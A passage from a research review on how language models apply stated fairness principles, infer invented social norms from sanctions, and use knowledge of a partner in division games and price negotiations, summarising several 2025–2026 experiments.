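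A model that treats a partner's stated principle as evidence has to account for why the partner would state it. Suppose half of all partners refuse anything under $7, while the other half would take $5 but cite any principle that gets them more. Either kind would say "split by contribution" after putting in $7, so the statement doesn't distinguish them. Offering $7 leaves the model with $3 for certain, and offering $5 earns it $2.50 on average, so it should offer $7 unless it is more than 60% sure that the partner would accept $5. If the partner had put in only $3, the same statement would be far more informative, because a partner who was just trying to get more wouldn't make it.

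| Use of the principle | Players earned their contributions | A coin toss set the contributions | Players earned them, but the partner can't refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | $7 | $7 | $7 |
| Evidence | $7, or $5 if the partner is probably bluffing | the same | $0 |
| Argument | $7 | $5 | $7 |

The evidence row assumes a model that acts only to increase its own money and expects no further rounds. The argument row assumes a model that counts contributions only if the players earned them. An offer of $7 in the original game is consistent with all three uses, so an experimenter would need at least one of the other two versions to distinguish them.

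### A tournament of written principles

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) tests how models apply a written principle when the partner also has one. It uses nine strategies, each a short document in plain English. In each round, the dictator is assigned one strategy and the recipient another. A model reads both documents and decides whether the dictator shares the money equally or takes all of it.

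In the tournament, the model is prompted to follow only the dictator's strategy rather than choose its own offer. The prompt includes the recipient's document because the dictator's rule may depend on it. The tournament therefore tests how models follow a principle given as an instruction, not whether a partner's principle changes how much a model would choose to give.

| Type | Strategy | Shares if |
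|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Generous | always |
| Unconditional | Selfish | never |
| Trait test | Intelligence | the recipient's decisions depend in a non-trivial way on whom it faces |
| Trait test | Anti-exploiter | the recipient seems cooperative or kind |
| Trait test | Universalizability | copies of the recipient would share with one another |
| Reciprocity | Conditional cooperator | the recipient shares with those who reciprocate, and not with others |
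| Reciprocity | Mirror | the recipient would share with Mirror |
| Treatment of third parties | Cooperation coalition | the recipient is cooperative but not generous to selfish players |
| Treatment of third parties | Chivalry | the recipient would share with someone who always shares |

Claude Opus 4.6 decided whether to share in all 81 pairings of strategies, including each strategy against itself, and shared in 55. All seven conditional strategies took everything from Selfish. Mirror, Anti-exploiter and Universalizability shared with all the rest, and Conditional cooperator and Intelligence shared with all the rest except Generous. Cooperation coalition shared only with itself, Mirror and Conditional cooperator. Chivalry took from the four strategies that took from Generous (Selfish, Conditional cooperator, Intelligence and Cooperation coalition).

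Cooperation coalition and Chivalry took from each other, although both reward cooperation and punish selfishness. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous because Generous subsidizes selfish players, and Chivalry punishes anyone who takes from Generous. Stastny and colleagues warned that negotiators with incompatible norms would miss deals both sides wanted, and that happened here even though each side could read the other's norm in full.

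Mirror scored highest, just ahead of Cooperation coalition, and Selfish scored lowest. This ranking depends on Glass's assumption that the value of extra money falls sharply the more one has, so that receiving a share adds about five times as much value as giving one takes away.

The decisions also provide a check on how well the model understands the recipient's document. To apply Mirror's rule, Opus 4.6 has to predict whether each recipient would share with Mirror. In a separate round, it makes that very decision on the recipient's behalf. The two agree for all eight of Mirror's opponents. Chivalry's rule requires a prediction of how each recipient would treat Generous, and those predictions match in all nine cases. So Opus 4.6 can usually work out what a stated principle implies for a case its author didn't mention, which a negotiator would also need to do. (Some of these predictions are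 easy, since only Selfish refuses to share with Mirror.)

### Where the readings differ

When Glass had two newer models decide the same pairings, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Opus 4.6 on 79 of the 81 and Claude Fable 5 on 78. (A safety filter blocked eight of Fable 5's rounds, all involving Chivalry, so Claude Opus 4.8 decided those instead.)

These figures slightly overstate the agreement, because acting for Generous or Selfish requires no interpretation. The three models disagreed on five of the other 63 pairings. They differed over whether Intelligence counts as a reciprocator, whether Anti-exploiter and Universalizability are too soft on selfish players, and how Chivalry and Conditional cooperator should classify each other.

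Glass mentions that models occasionally misread cooperative strategies but gives no clear example. The closest may be a disputed pairing in which Opus 4.6 had Conditional cooperator share with Chivalry, which takes everything from it. According to its document, Conditional cooperator wants to avoid subsidizing players who don't reciprocate, but it should also give ambiguous recipients the benefit of the doubt, so the decision is defensible.

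A stated principle can also fail to settle what the players should do. If two players both follow the rule "I'll share if you would", both sharing and both taking are consistent with it. In one round, Opus 4.6 had to decide what two copies of Mirror would do. It concluded that they would share, partly because the strategy is cooperative. Glass considers this the likely intention of Mirror's author, but the document doesn't say so. A negotiator might make the same cooperative assumption when a partner's principle is vague.

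With a small change, the tournament would test whether models adjust their offers. The experimenter could remove the dictator's document and let the model choose any split of the money after reading the recipient's document.

### What models endorse on their own

To weigh a principle as an argument, a model has to compare it with some standard of its own. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked four models from 2024 to act as outside planners and divide goods fairly among people who valued them differently. One example has three goods and two people.

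| Good | Value to person 1 | Value to person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 35 |
| B | 20 | 40 |
| C | 35 | 25 |

The largest total value, 120, comes from giving A and C to person 1 and B to person 2. To make the worse-off person as well off as possible, the planner should give A to person 1 and B and C to person 2, for values of 45 to person 1 and 65 to person 2. Equal outcomes require giving C to person 1 and A to person 2, worth 35 to each, and throwing B away. An allocation is envy-free if neither person would prefer the other's goods. The planner can achieve this by giving A to person 1 and B to person 2 and discarding C.

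Hosseini and Khanna gave the models ten problems from an earlier experiment with people, 100 times each. People chose the most equal division possible in 31% of their answers, compared with 7% to 9% for the models. Llama 3 chose a division with the largest total in 36% of its answers, three times as often as people did.

Some models answered very differently when they could choose from a menu of four or five divisions. GPT-4o picked the one with equal outcomes more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so more than 70% of the time in four of them. Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro still almost never chose it. The models' explanations suggest that when they had to construct a division themselves, they often handed out the goods one at a time to whoever valued each most, which rarely leads to equal outcomes. GPT-4o and Claude may have preferred equality in that task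 too but failed to find the division that achieved it.

Even when told that it cared about minimizing inequality, GPT-4o produced the most equal division only about 17% of the time, and the other models did worse. A negotiator could therefore accept its partner's principle and still make an offer that violates it. This is unlikely when dividing $10 by contribution, but it could easily happen with bundles of goods.

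Hosseini and Khanna also added information to the menu. When they told the models how many people had chosen each option, every model's most common choice changed. Adding step-by-step explanations of why the options were fair had inconsistent effects. This is weak evidence that these models responded more to what people consider fair than to arguments about why it is fair.

In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) made the model one of four players sharing ten items and had it judge its own portion. In one scenario, the model is a pirate who receives a trophy and jacket worth $73 of the $236 treasure, or 31%. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Terra, were stricter than people. They were more likely to approve envy-free divisions, but their approval fell sharply for divisions that met only weaker standards.

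The models' standards also depended on the question. Han and colleagues read the reasoning of three models, including DeepSeek-R1. When a model saw only its own items and had to say whether its share was acceptable, it compared the share with a quarter of the total. When it saw everyone's items and could swap with another pirate, it mostly reasoned about its own payoff. (Envy-free divisions were an exception, because they prompted reasoning about envy under either question.)

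A partner who says "split by contribution" also makes the question seem to be about contributions. That alone might move the offer toward $7, much as an offer can move toward a number mentioned in the conversation, even if the model has not followed or agreed with the principle.

### Arguing over principles

*Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) has groups of agents debate fairness principles. It repeats an experiment in which 34 groups of five students chose a rule for distributing income in a hypothetical society, without knowing which income class they would belong to. The groups could choose to maximize the minimum income, the average income, the average with a guaranteed minimum, or the average with a limit on inequality.

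Of the 33 AI groups, 29 chose the principle of the highest average with a guaranteed minimum, as did 23 of the 34 human groups. The agents' individual rankings also moved closer to the group's choice during the discussion than people's did.

The agents may have found one another's arguments persuasive, but they may also have followed the majority, and many started close to the final choice. The results also varied with features unrelated to the quality of an argument. Groups with English personas failed to agree in 4 of 34 cases, compared with 15 of 34 for groups with Spanish ones. Groups built on Chinese models chose the highest minimum income in 14 of 33 cases, compared with 4 of 33 for groups built on American models. A clearer test of persuasion would add a scripted member who defends an unpopular principle, with a good argument in some groups and an irrelevant one in others.

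*Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Binkyte, 2025) reports a pilot simulation in which agents received proposals to divide resources 5:5, 6:4 or 7:3. The proposals were respectful or dismissive in tone and came with or without a justification. Both tone and justification affected whether the agents accepted, even when the split was the same.

Those agents were deciding whether to accept a proposal, so we can't infer from the pilot whether a partner's justification would change what a model offers. We also can't tell whether the agents judged the reason or merely noticed that there was one, because the comparison was only between proposals with a reason and proposals without one. Proposals with an irrelevant reason would be a useful control, as in the group debates.

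### When words and conduct conflict

In Glass's tournament, a partner's document determines what it does, so its words and conduct can't conflict. But in an ordinary negotiation, a partner may act against the moral principle it states, or cite one purely as a tactic. No published experiment seems to have tested how models respond when a partner's conduct in a division game contradicts its stated principle, so we don't know whether they follow the principle or the conduct.

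A partner's conduct should usually count for more than its stated principle, because stating a principle costs nothing while refusing an offer costs money. Suppose the partner in the opening example asks for $7 but then accepts $5, and partners give the wrong reply 10% of the time. The probability that it was bluffing rises from 50% to 90%. Offering $5 again then earns $4.10 on average, compared with $2.70 for offering $7, so one acceptance is enough to outweigh the partner's words.

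The missing experiment would use a scripted partner that states one fairness rule and applies another. In the last round before the test, the partner would put in $7 of $10. In the test, it would put in $4 of $20. The model's offer would then differ depending on whether it followed the stated rule, followed the rule the partner applied, or copied the partner.

| Partner's words and conduct | Model follows the words | Model follows the conduct | Model repeats the last accepted offer |
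|---|---|---|---|
| Says "by contribution", but accepts $5 and refuses $4 | $4 | $10 | $5 |
| Says "equal shares", but accepts $7 and refuses $6 | $10 | $4 | $7 |

The history would have to include several totals and contributions to distinguish a share from a fixed amount. A model that offers $10 to both partners is probably using its default. The experimenter should also test the history and the statement separately to measure the effect of each.

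In the simulation in *Learning to Be Fair*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, agents with different roles and moral commitments negotiate allocations by giving one another feedback in words. An experimenter could script one agent to profess one commitment and act on another, to see how the others respond.

Further controls could come from *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), which studies free, non-binding messages in repeated games. It separates the effect of a message's strategic content from the effects of generic text, who the message is attributed to, and how it interacts with observed behavior. In a division game, the experimenter could replace the partner's principle with small talk, or attribute the principle to a stranger who isn't playing. If the offer moves just as far when the principle comes from the stranger, the model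 is reacting to the words in its prompt rather than to information about the partner.

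## Can models work out an unfamiliar norm from sanctions?

A model that offers $5 after its partner refuses $3 may just be recalling that people often share money equally, because even splits are common in its training text. An experimenter can avoid this ambiguity by inventing a rule that nobody has written about. A model can learn such a rule only from what others do and from their sanctions, the penalties or refusals they impose on someone who breaks it.

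### Why researchers invent norms

Standard laboratory games may be too familiar to test whether models can work out a new norm. In the "naming game", players try to agree on a name for something, and an earlier study concluded that language models playing it spontaneously develop shared conventions. Barrie and Tornberg (2025) argue in *Emergent LLM Behaviors are Observationally Equivalent to Data Leakage* that the models recognized the game and reproduced conventions from their training data. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues raise a similar worry about games that show players exactly how their actions affect their payoffs. The ultimatum game is just as vulnerable, since DeepSeek-R1 recalled typical human offers while deciding what to offer.

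Arbitrary norms are also fairly realistic. Human groups enforce many rules with no practical purpose, such as dress codes and greeting rituals, and newcomers have to learn them.

A researcher who prefers realistic norms can instead test two opposite ones. In *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026), a model joins a group chat whose other members, also played by a language model, follow an unstated norm and react badly when the newcomer breaks it. Some groups use first names and others use formal titles. Across six models, compliance was 99.3% in the informal groups and 64.3% in the formal ones. The models were mostly behaving as they usually do in the informal groups, so testing only those groups would have wrongly suggested that they learn norms almost perfectly. Similarly, if a model offers half by default, its equal offers to a partner who insists on equal shares don't show that it learned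 the partner's norm.

### A debate with a hidden entry rule

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, put a newcomer into a small community of language models that discuss difficult multiple-choice questions. The newcomer is Gemma 3 4B, a small model that answers more accurately when it can see the reasoning of the two established members, both GPT-5 nano. These two share their reasoning only if the newcomer's last message follows the community's norm. Otherwise they reply "No response." without explaining why. Over 50 questions, the newcomer mostly watches at first, then gradually takes part more.

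Wynn and colleagues took 38 of the 48 norms from simple, checkable writing instructions, such as including a light-bulb emoji, using the word "true" exactly twice, or staying under 30 words. The other ten use made-up words. For example, a message may have to begin with "gramblix" or use "velmish" in place of "a".

Memory alone was not enough for a newcomer to learn these norms. With a record of its last ten debates in its prompt, the newcomer rarely followed the norms and answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly. Replacing the small model with a version of Claude Sonnet didn't help much.

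Wynn and colleagues then added a component that rewrites the newcomer's message before the members see it. They built four versions.

| Component | How it works |
|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Rewrites the message to match the members' past conversations, without stating a rule |
| Infer + Edit | Writes down the norm in a sentence or two, then rewrites the message to follow it |
| Contrastive | Compares the members' messages with newcomer messages that got no response, states a rule, and revises it as evidence arrives |
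| Theory of Mind | Estimates what each member believes the norm is, then combines these estimates with its own guess |

All four can run on a stronger model than the newcomer. With Gemma 4 31B, the messages followed the norm 69% of the time on average, and about 35% of the time with either Qwen3 8B or GPT-5 nano. Infer + Edit varied the most, from 6% with Qwen3 8B to 63% with Gemma 4 31B.

Direct Edit did best overall, at 61%, without producing an explicit rule. A newcomer can therefore follow most of these norms by surface imitation. Success also depended on details that have little to do with understanding the community, such as which word a norm required. When messages had to begin with "gramblix", Direct Edit on Qwen3 8B complied 62% of the time, but when the word was "zorbax", it complied only 2% of the time.

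The memory-only result probably understates what models can do without such a component. The newcomer's instructions told it to re-establish dialogue if others stopped engaging but didn't mention a hidden rule. The prompts for the last three components did mention one, and the prompt for Direct Edit asked for messages consistent with the members' communication patterns. Some of the improvement may have come from telling the model what to look for. Adding one sentence about a possible hidden rule to the memory-only newcomer's instructions would be an easy way to test this.

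The prompts may have limited the components in other ways. The Contrastive component's editing prompt forbade special characters, although more than a dozen of the norms require one. This could explain why, with Qwen3 8B, the component often included a plain asterisk but never a star emoji. The Theory of Mind component's prompts instructed it to ignore differences in length, even though some of the norms are about length.

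### Copying habits along with the rule

Wynn and colleagues tested whether the newcomer could tell a norm from a quirk by giving individual members quirks that the community didn't enforce. For example, the norm might be to include a smiley, while one member writes in lowercase and another uses a lot of exclamation marks. If the newcomer picked up at least one quirk, they counted it as over-imitation.

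The newcomer could separate the norm from the quirks in two ways. It could look for the behavior that all members shared, since each quirk belonged to only one member. It could also leave out the exclamation marks, and a useful reply would show that they weren't required.

The combinations of component and model that followed the norm most often also copied the most quirks. Wynn and colleagues plot the copying rates without giving exact numbers, but many combinations copied quirks more often than they followed the norm. Taking sanctions into account, as the Contrastive and Theory of Mind components do, reduced the copying somewhat.

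The written rules show the same confusion. In one community, the norm was to include a lightning bolt, and the quirks were a star and the words "side" and "velmish". The Theory of Mind component's rule required all four. In another community, the norm was to include a star, but the Contrastive component's rule named "velmish" and omitted the star.

The comparison between quirks and norms exaggerates the problem, though. With three quirks and one norm, a newcomer that copies each feature half the time would follow the norm in 50% of its messages but copy at least one quirk in 87.5%. It might also use an ordinary word like "side" without copying anyone. And Direct Edit was instructed to match the members' way of communicating, so copying their quirks was part of the task.

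Copying everything is also sensible when it carries no penalty. A newcomer that includes all four features always gets its reply, but it never learns which ones were required, just as a proposer that always offers half never learns the lowest offer its partner would accept.

Wynn and colleagues therefore gave copying a downside by limiting the newcomer to 200 words, and they told both the newcomer and the added component about the limit. The members' quirks now included opening with a Shakespearean sonnet, writing a sentence for every letter of the alphabet, and listing at least twelve numbered steps. A newcomer that copied the sonnet would have little room left for its answer or for the norm. Wynn and colleagues cite research in which preschool children copied fewer pointless actions when copying had a downside.

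Accuracy and norm-following fell steeply for nearly every combination. Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model, dropped by more than half on both measures. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying despite the penalty.

They infer this from the drop in performance, which fits their explanation because it was largest for the combinations that had copied most in the first test. However, a sonnet and an alphabet of sentences also make the members' conversations much longer, so a lightning bolt is harder to notice. Counting the sonnets in the newcomer's own messages would settle the question.

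### Fifty rules and a red X

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models in a setting where imitation is less useful. The newcomer moves around a grid representing a café with five to nine other agents, who are divided into three groups by shirt color. It has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. A hidden norm forbids some moves. The newcomer can still make them, but it loses 20 points for each violation and earns only 10 for reaching a goal. A red X marks any agent that breaks the norm, so everyone can see the sanction.

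The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café, choosing a move and writing down its current belief about the norm at each step. Li and colleagues then freeze that belief and test the newcomer with new starting positions and goals, first in the café and then in another place, such as a library or a bank. They design each test so that the shortest route breaks the norm. Joint success means reaching both goals without any violations.

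The table shows joint success in the café for each of the four kinds of norm. The second-to-last column is for GPT-5.6 Sol when Li and colleagues told it the norm, and the last column is for people.

| Kind of norm | Number | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Leave only by the left door | 69.4% | 69.4% | 100% | 100% |
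| Procedure | 11 | Move only on even-numbered turns | 48.5% | 45.5% | 84.8% | 100% |
| Coordination | 16 | Queue in a zigzag | 66.7% | 20.8% | 91.7% | 88% |
| Allocation | 11 | Fill the seats from left to right | 30.3% | 48.5% | 84.8% | 67% |
| All | 50 | | 55.3% | 44.0% | 90.7% | 88.0% |

Claude Opus 5 did best, with 55.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came third, with 24.0%. The four smaller open models scored between 0% and 3.3%. Opus 5 reached 95.7% of its goals, so it had little trouble with the task itself. GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled when it knew the norm, so most of its failures came from not having learned it. In unfamiliar places, Opus 5's score fell only slightly, to 51.3%.

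Fifty people each tried two of 25 norms, and Li and colleagues kept the best result for each norm. The human score of 88% therefore shows that people can solve these problems, but a typical person probably scored lower.

Allocation norms, which determine who gets a limited resource, are the kind of norm most similar to dividing money. Opus 5 and people both did worst on this kind, but GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on it than on norms overall.

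Li and colleagues also ran their own test of over-imitation. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still scored 100% on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm. On one of the other two, it took the pauses as evidence of a queueing rule and failed to learn which door was off limits.

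This is some evidence that a frontier model, unlike the smaller models in *Reading the Room*, doesn't copy indiscriminately. But Li and colleagues picked norms that the model had already mastered, and the red X shows exactly when an agent has done something wrong. A newcomer who gets the reply "No response." has to work out which of the message's many features was at fault.

Opus 5 also inferred many rules that didn't exist. Li and colleagues split the models' final beliefs into separate rules and had GPT-5.6 Sol classify them. Of Opus 5's rules, 43% had no basis in the true norm and another 29% restated its instructions. In one case, it learned the correct shape of the queue but added a compulsory exit route and several areas to avoid. Following an invented rule may only lead the model to take a detour, so the model can have a high joint success rate despite a poor understanding of the norm.

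### Whose punishments do models learn from?

The models' beliefs improved most after they broke the norm themselves, less after they saw someone else break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. The stronger models learned quickly for about 50 steps and then largely stopped, even though they kept breaking the norm and receiving sanctions.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred a rule that agents must keep more than six cells away from members of other groups. Between steps 40 and 96, it saw other agents come closer 173 times without any sanction. The community sanctions every violation, so the first of these approaches should have been enough to reject the rule. The model dropped it only after being sanctioned itself. People, by contrast, said they learned mostly by watching others or by combining what they saw with their own mistakes.

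This gap may come partly from how the models learned about sanctions. When the newcomer was sanctioned, the model read this in the prompt, and the newcomer's memory of recent steps recorded it. When another agent was sanctioned, the model had to spot a red X in a picture, and the X disappeared after one step. Describing everyone's sanctions in text would show how much of the gap remains.

The group chats in *SCENE* suggest that some models learn from watching. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make fewer mistakes after their first one if they had seen more examples of the norm before it. The correlations were −0.33 and −0.24, compared with close to zero for the four open models. This could happen without learning, because a model that rarely breaks a norm by default makes its first mistake late and few mistakes after that. But the open models faced the same norms and showed almost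 no correlation, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation.

After a sanction, Opus 4.7 backed down in 84.3% of cases and Mistral Medium 3.1, the weakest of the six, in 57.6%. Jacniacki and Bilski, who work for the company Humalike, used a language model to judge the responses and counted an apology as backing down. A model can apologize without identifying what it did wrong, much as a proposer can raise its offer without identifying why the partner refused. Models backed down more often after direct complaints (80%) than after mocking ones (61%).

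Training brought only limited improvement. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. In the most successful version, the model practiced choosing permissible moves and judging whether other agents' moves broke the norm. It became much better at both exercises, and its accuracy in judging others' moves rose from 53% to 84%. But its joint success in the full test rose only from 0% to 13.7% (7 of 51 episodes), and its beliefs still barely changed after it saw other agents violate or comply with a norm. The result suggests that a model can learn to judge whether an act breaks a norm without learning to discover new norms, though a 4-billion-parameter model is a weak basis for conclusions about larger ones.

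### From red X's to rejected offers

The models in *NormGym* made the best use of sanctions for their own acts, and a rejected offer is a sanction of this kind. It is also unusually clear, because the proposer has offered a single number and doesn't have to work out which part of a long message caused the refusal. This suggests that current frontier models can learn something from a partner's refusals.

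Other evidence about the partner may be less useful to the models. A partner that always gives 40% as proposer is an example of someone else complying with a norm, and such examples barely changed the models' beliefs. The test in which a model watches its partner deal with a third party relies entirely on this sort of evidence, so a model could fail it and still learn well from refusals of its own offers. An accepted offer falls somewhere in between, because it goes unpunished, like the 173 moves that GPT-5.6 Sol ignored, but is the model's own act.

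Success in division games is also less informative because the games are easier. A refusal of $3 usually suggests that the proposer should offer more, but a red X at the left door of the café doesn't show whether the right door or the bottom one is allowed. The raise-after-rejection rule therefore has no equivalent in the café. A model dividing money can also fall back on an even split, which most partners accept. With an invented norm, the only fallback may be to do nothing. When Li and colleagues trained simple game-playing programs from scratch, one program reached all its goals in the café if violations and collisions carried no penalty. With the penalties, it reached 11% of its goals and stood still for more than half of its steps.

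*Reading the Room* includes a few numerical limits, which look more like an acceptance threshold. Averaged over components and models, newcomers stayed under 50 words 23% of the time when the norm required it, and under 30 words 15% of the time. But when a newcomer's 80-word message gets no response, nothing indicates that its length was the problem, so these low rates are probably a poor guide to how well models would find a partner's threshold.

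Both studies also leave out the strategic refusals that complicate repeated bargaining. Their communities apply a fixed norm and have nothing to gain from rejecting acceptable behavior. The models had difficulty even with these honest, consistent sanctions, which suggests they would do worse with strategic ones.

An experimenter could introduce an arbitrary norm into a division game, for example by having the partner accept only multiples of $3. With $10 to divide, the model sees the partner accept $3 and $6 and refuse $4, $5 and $7. The total then rises to $20, and the model has to offer $10, $15 or $16. A model that falls back on an even split would offer $10, and one that plays safe by being generous would offer $16. Only $15 follows the partner's rule. Repeating the test with other totals and multiples would rule out lucky guesses.

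However, a model could solve this as a number puzzle without any idea of what a norm is. Invented norms prevent a model from relying on memory, but they also have no purpose that could guide it in a new situation. In the capped game described earlier, knowing why the partner refuses low offers was enough to predict that it would accept $2. Nobody could make a comparable prediction about an arbitrary rule that requires "gramblix".

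## Do models use what they have inferred about a partner?

A model may infer that its partner wants at least 40% but not use this when making an offer. Describing what a partner wants and acting on it are separate abilities. In the five-round ultimatum games described earlier, asking proposers to describe the partner's state of mind improved only their opening offers, made before the partner had done anything.

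The most detailed evidence on this gap comes from negotiations over prices and contracts. The partners in those experiments want a cheaper car or a better price, so the results show whether models use what they know about a partner, but not whether they would use knowledge of a partner's fairness norm.

### Bargaining with the other side's priorities in hand

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, gave models the description and watched what they did with it. Qwen3-235B, an open model from 2025, played both the buyer and the seller of a car. The two sides negotiated ten terms, including price, delivery date, warranty and the trade-in value of the buyer's old car. In each trial, the researchers randomly set how much each side cared about each term.

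In some trials, one or both sides received a list of the other's priorities, ranked as critical, important or flexible. The list came with advice on exploiting it, such as demanding something in return for whatever the other side badly needed. The table gives the results of 100 trials per condition. A score of 0 is the point at which an agent should walk away, and 1 is its ideal deal.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Sum | Talks that failed |
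|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

Information raised the joint score by up to 5%, but informed sellers didn't benefit. When only the seller had a list, the buyer gained 0.069, more than three times its standard error, and the seller lost 0.044, less than twice its standard error. When Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, the buyer's gain was almost identical and the seller's loss shrank to 0.016. It's therefore safer to conclude that the list didn't help sellers than that it hurt them.

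The scores also seem to leave out failed talks. If a failure counts as zero for both sides, the average joint score falls from 0.95 with no information to 0.87 with an informed seller. But the failure rates are noisy. The same uninformed setup failed 13% of the time in the first experiment and 5% in the second.

### What the agents believed and what they gave away

The sellers might have overlooked the list. To check, Cosentino and colleagues had a language model extract each agent's beliefs about the other side from its reasoning. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important terms and got the direction right. Informed buyers were over 70% accurate by the middle of the negotiation, and sellers improved more slowly. One informed buyer named the seller's top three priorities before anyone had made an offer.

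An informed agent only had to repeat the list in its prompt, so this accuracy doesn't show that it can infer preferences from a partner's conduct. Uninformed agents also did better than chance, which is better evidence of inference, but some of the answers follow from the roles alone, since every seller wants a higher price.

Cosentino and colleagues then measured two things each time an agent revised its offer, the concession *c* and the agent's own gain *g*:

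$$c = \sum_{f} \max(0,\; d_f\,\Delta_f) \qquad\qquad g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \operatorname{sign}(\theta_k)\,\Delta_k$$

Each Δ is how far the agent moved its offer on one term, on a scale from 0 to 1. The concession is the sum of the moves on terms that the agent identifies in its reasoning as important to the partner, where *d* is +1 or −1 depending on which direction the agent thinks the partner prefers. Moves against that preference count as zero. The own gain is the average move on the *K* terms that matter most to the agent, and θ is the agent's weight on each term.

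Suppose a seller cares most about a high price, a low trade-in value and a late delivery. It believes the buyer wants a lower price, so it cuts the price by 0.1. If it changes nothing else, its concession is 0.1 and its own gain is about −0.03, so it has not made a trade. If it also lowers the trade-in value by 0.25, the revision counts as a trade because its concession is still 0.1 but its own gain is 0.05.

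The agents mostly made revisions of the first kind. When they conceded, their own gain was usually near zero or negative. With Qwen, when only one side had a list, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions.

These measures cover one revision at a time, so they don't show whether the partner reciprocates a concession on its next turn. The final deals suggest that reciprocation was rare, though. When the two sides preferred different car models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the car model or interior got almost the same price as sellers who didn't, with an average difference of under $1,000.

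The rules may have encouraged some of this. If an agent left a term out of its counteroffer, the software filled in the value from the other side's last offer, so it could concede a term by not mentioning it. The prompts also stressed that making a deal was important and that any deal above the walk-away point was better than none. However, both sides had the same rules and instructions, and Qwen's buyers tended to hold out against what they thought the seller wanted. DeepSeek-R1's buyers were more accommodating.

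In the 123 sedan deals, the first price named predicted the final price far better than either side's weight on price did. This is a correlation, like the one Ríos and colleagues found in their simulated sales, because the experimenters didn't randomize the opening price. But they did randomize the weights, so if the agents had traded according to their priorities, buyers who cared a lot about price should have paid noticeably less and given up something else.

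Cosentino and colleagues also tried to make the agents trade one term for another. Before every offer, each agent had to write a plan listing a term to concede, a term to demand in return, and a package combining the two. Among informed agents, the plan did not improve efficiency. The average distance to the nearest deal that neither side could improve on without hurting the other was 0.053 without the plan and 0.058 with it. In one exchange, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in. The seller replied by adding accessories and moving the trade-in back to $5,000. Each proposal was a sensible trade, but the seller's withdrew the trade-in value the buyer had asked for.

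The share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 20% with the plan, but the two runs of the uninformed setup differed by more than that.

The lists themselves did make deals more efficient, reducing that distance from 0.084 to 0.053. So the agents used what they knew to find better deals for the pair, but the informed side didn't claim a larger share of the benefit.

### Simulating the partner's replies

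A negotiator can't tell from a ranked list how its partner will respond to a particular offer. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made that prediction a separate step. In one of the paper's games, a buyer and a seller negotiate 20 times over an item that costs the seller 43 to produce. The buyer can pay up to 63, which leaves a surplus of 20 to divide.

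Both players could see what had happened in earlier negotiations. When this history was all they had to go on, two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly earned about as much in the last five negotiations as in the first five. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to adapt, but earnings would also have stayed flat if both players had learned equally well, because each one's progress would have cancelled out the other's.

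Their method is based on fictitious play, a procedure from game theory. The player counts how often its opponent has chosen each action, assumes that those frequencies will continue, and picks the best reply. Counting doesn't work for free-form messages because the exact wording rarely repeats, so Liu and colleagues used language models instead. The negotiator goes through four steps on each turn:

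1. A second model reads the history, summarizes the opponent's habits, and takes on the opponent's role.
2. The negotiator thinks of five strategies and writes an offer and a message for each.
3. For each of the five, the negotiator and the second model play out the rest of the negotiation.
4. The negotiator sends the candidate that earned the most in simulation.

When the second model isn't sure how the opponent would reply, it is instructed to assume the reply that is best for the negotiator. In an ultimatum game, a proposer using this rule would try offering 30% until it had evidence that the partner would refuse, and so would learn something about the partner's threshold.

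The table compares the full method with two simpler ones. In the first, a model judges the candidates without running simulations. In the second, the negotiator generates all the simulations in a single long answer. The figures are gains over the same negotiator with no extra steps.

| Negotiator | Judging candidates | Simulating in one answer | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, buyer | +0.7 | 0.0 | +3.0 |
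| Claude Sonnet 4, seller | +2.1 | +1.4 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3, buyer | +4.1 | +2.6 | +10.0 |
| Qwen3, seller | +18.1 | +11.1 | +18.5 |
| Llama 3.3, buyer | −1.8 | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Llama 3.3, seller | +10.6 | +5.3 | +14.7 |

Liu and colleagues don't state the units, but they are probably percentage points of the surplus, so a gain of 10 would be worth 2. The margins of error are roughly 1 to 3 points, which makes Claude's gains hard to tell apart.

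The full method had the largest gain in every row. For Qwen3 as seller, though, judging the candidates was almost as good, so most of that improvement came from considering several offers. Simulating the opponent mattered more for buyers.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether the negotiator would choose the same candidate with the simulated opponent as with the real one. Agreement increased as the history grew. This is good evidence that a model can extract a usable prediction from a partner's past behavior if prompted to do so in a separate step. But with four candidates per turn, the extra steps made Gemini use about 11 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models process).

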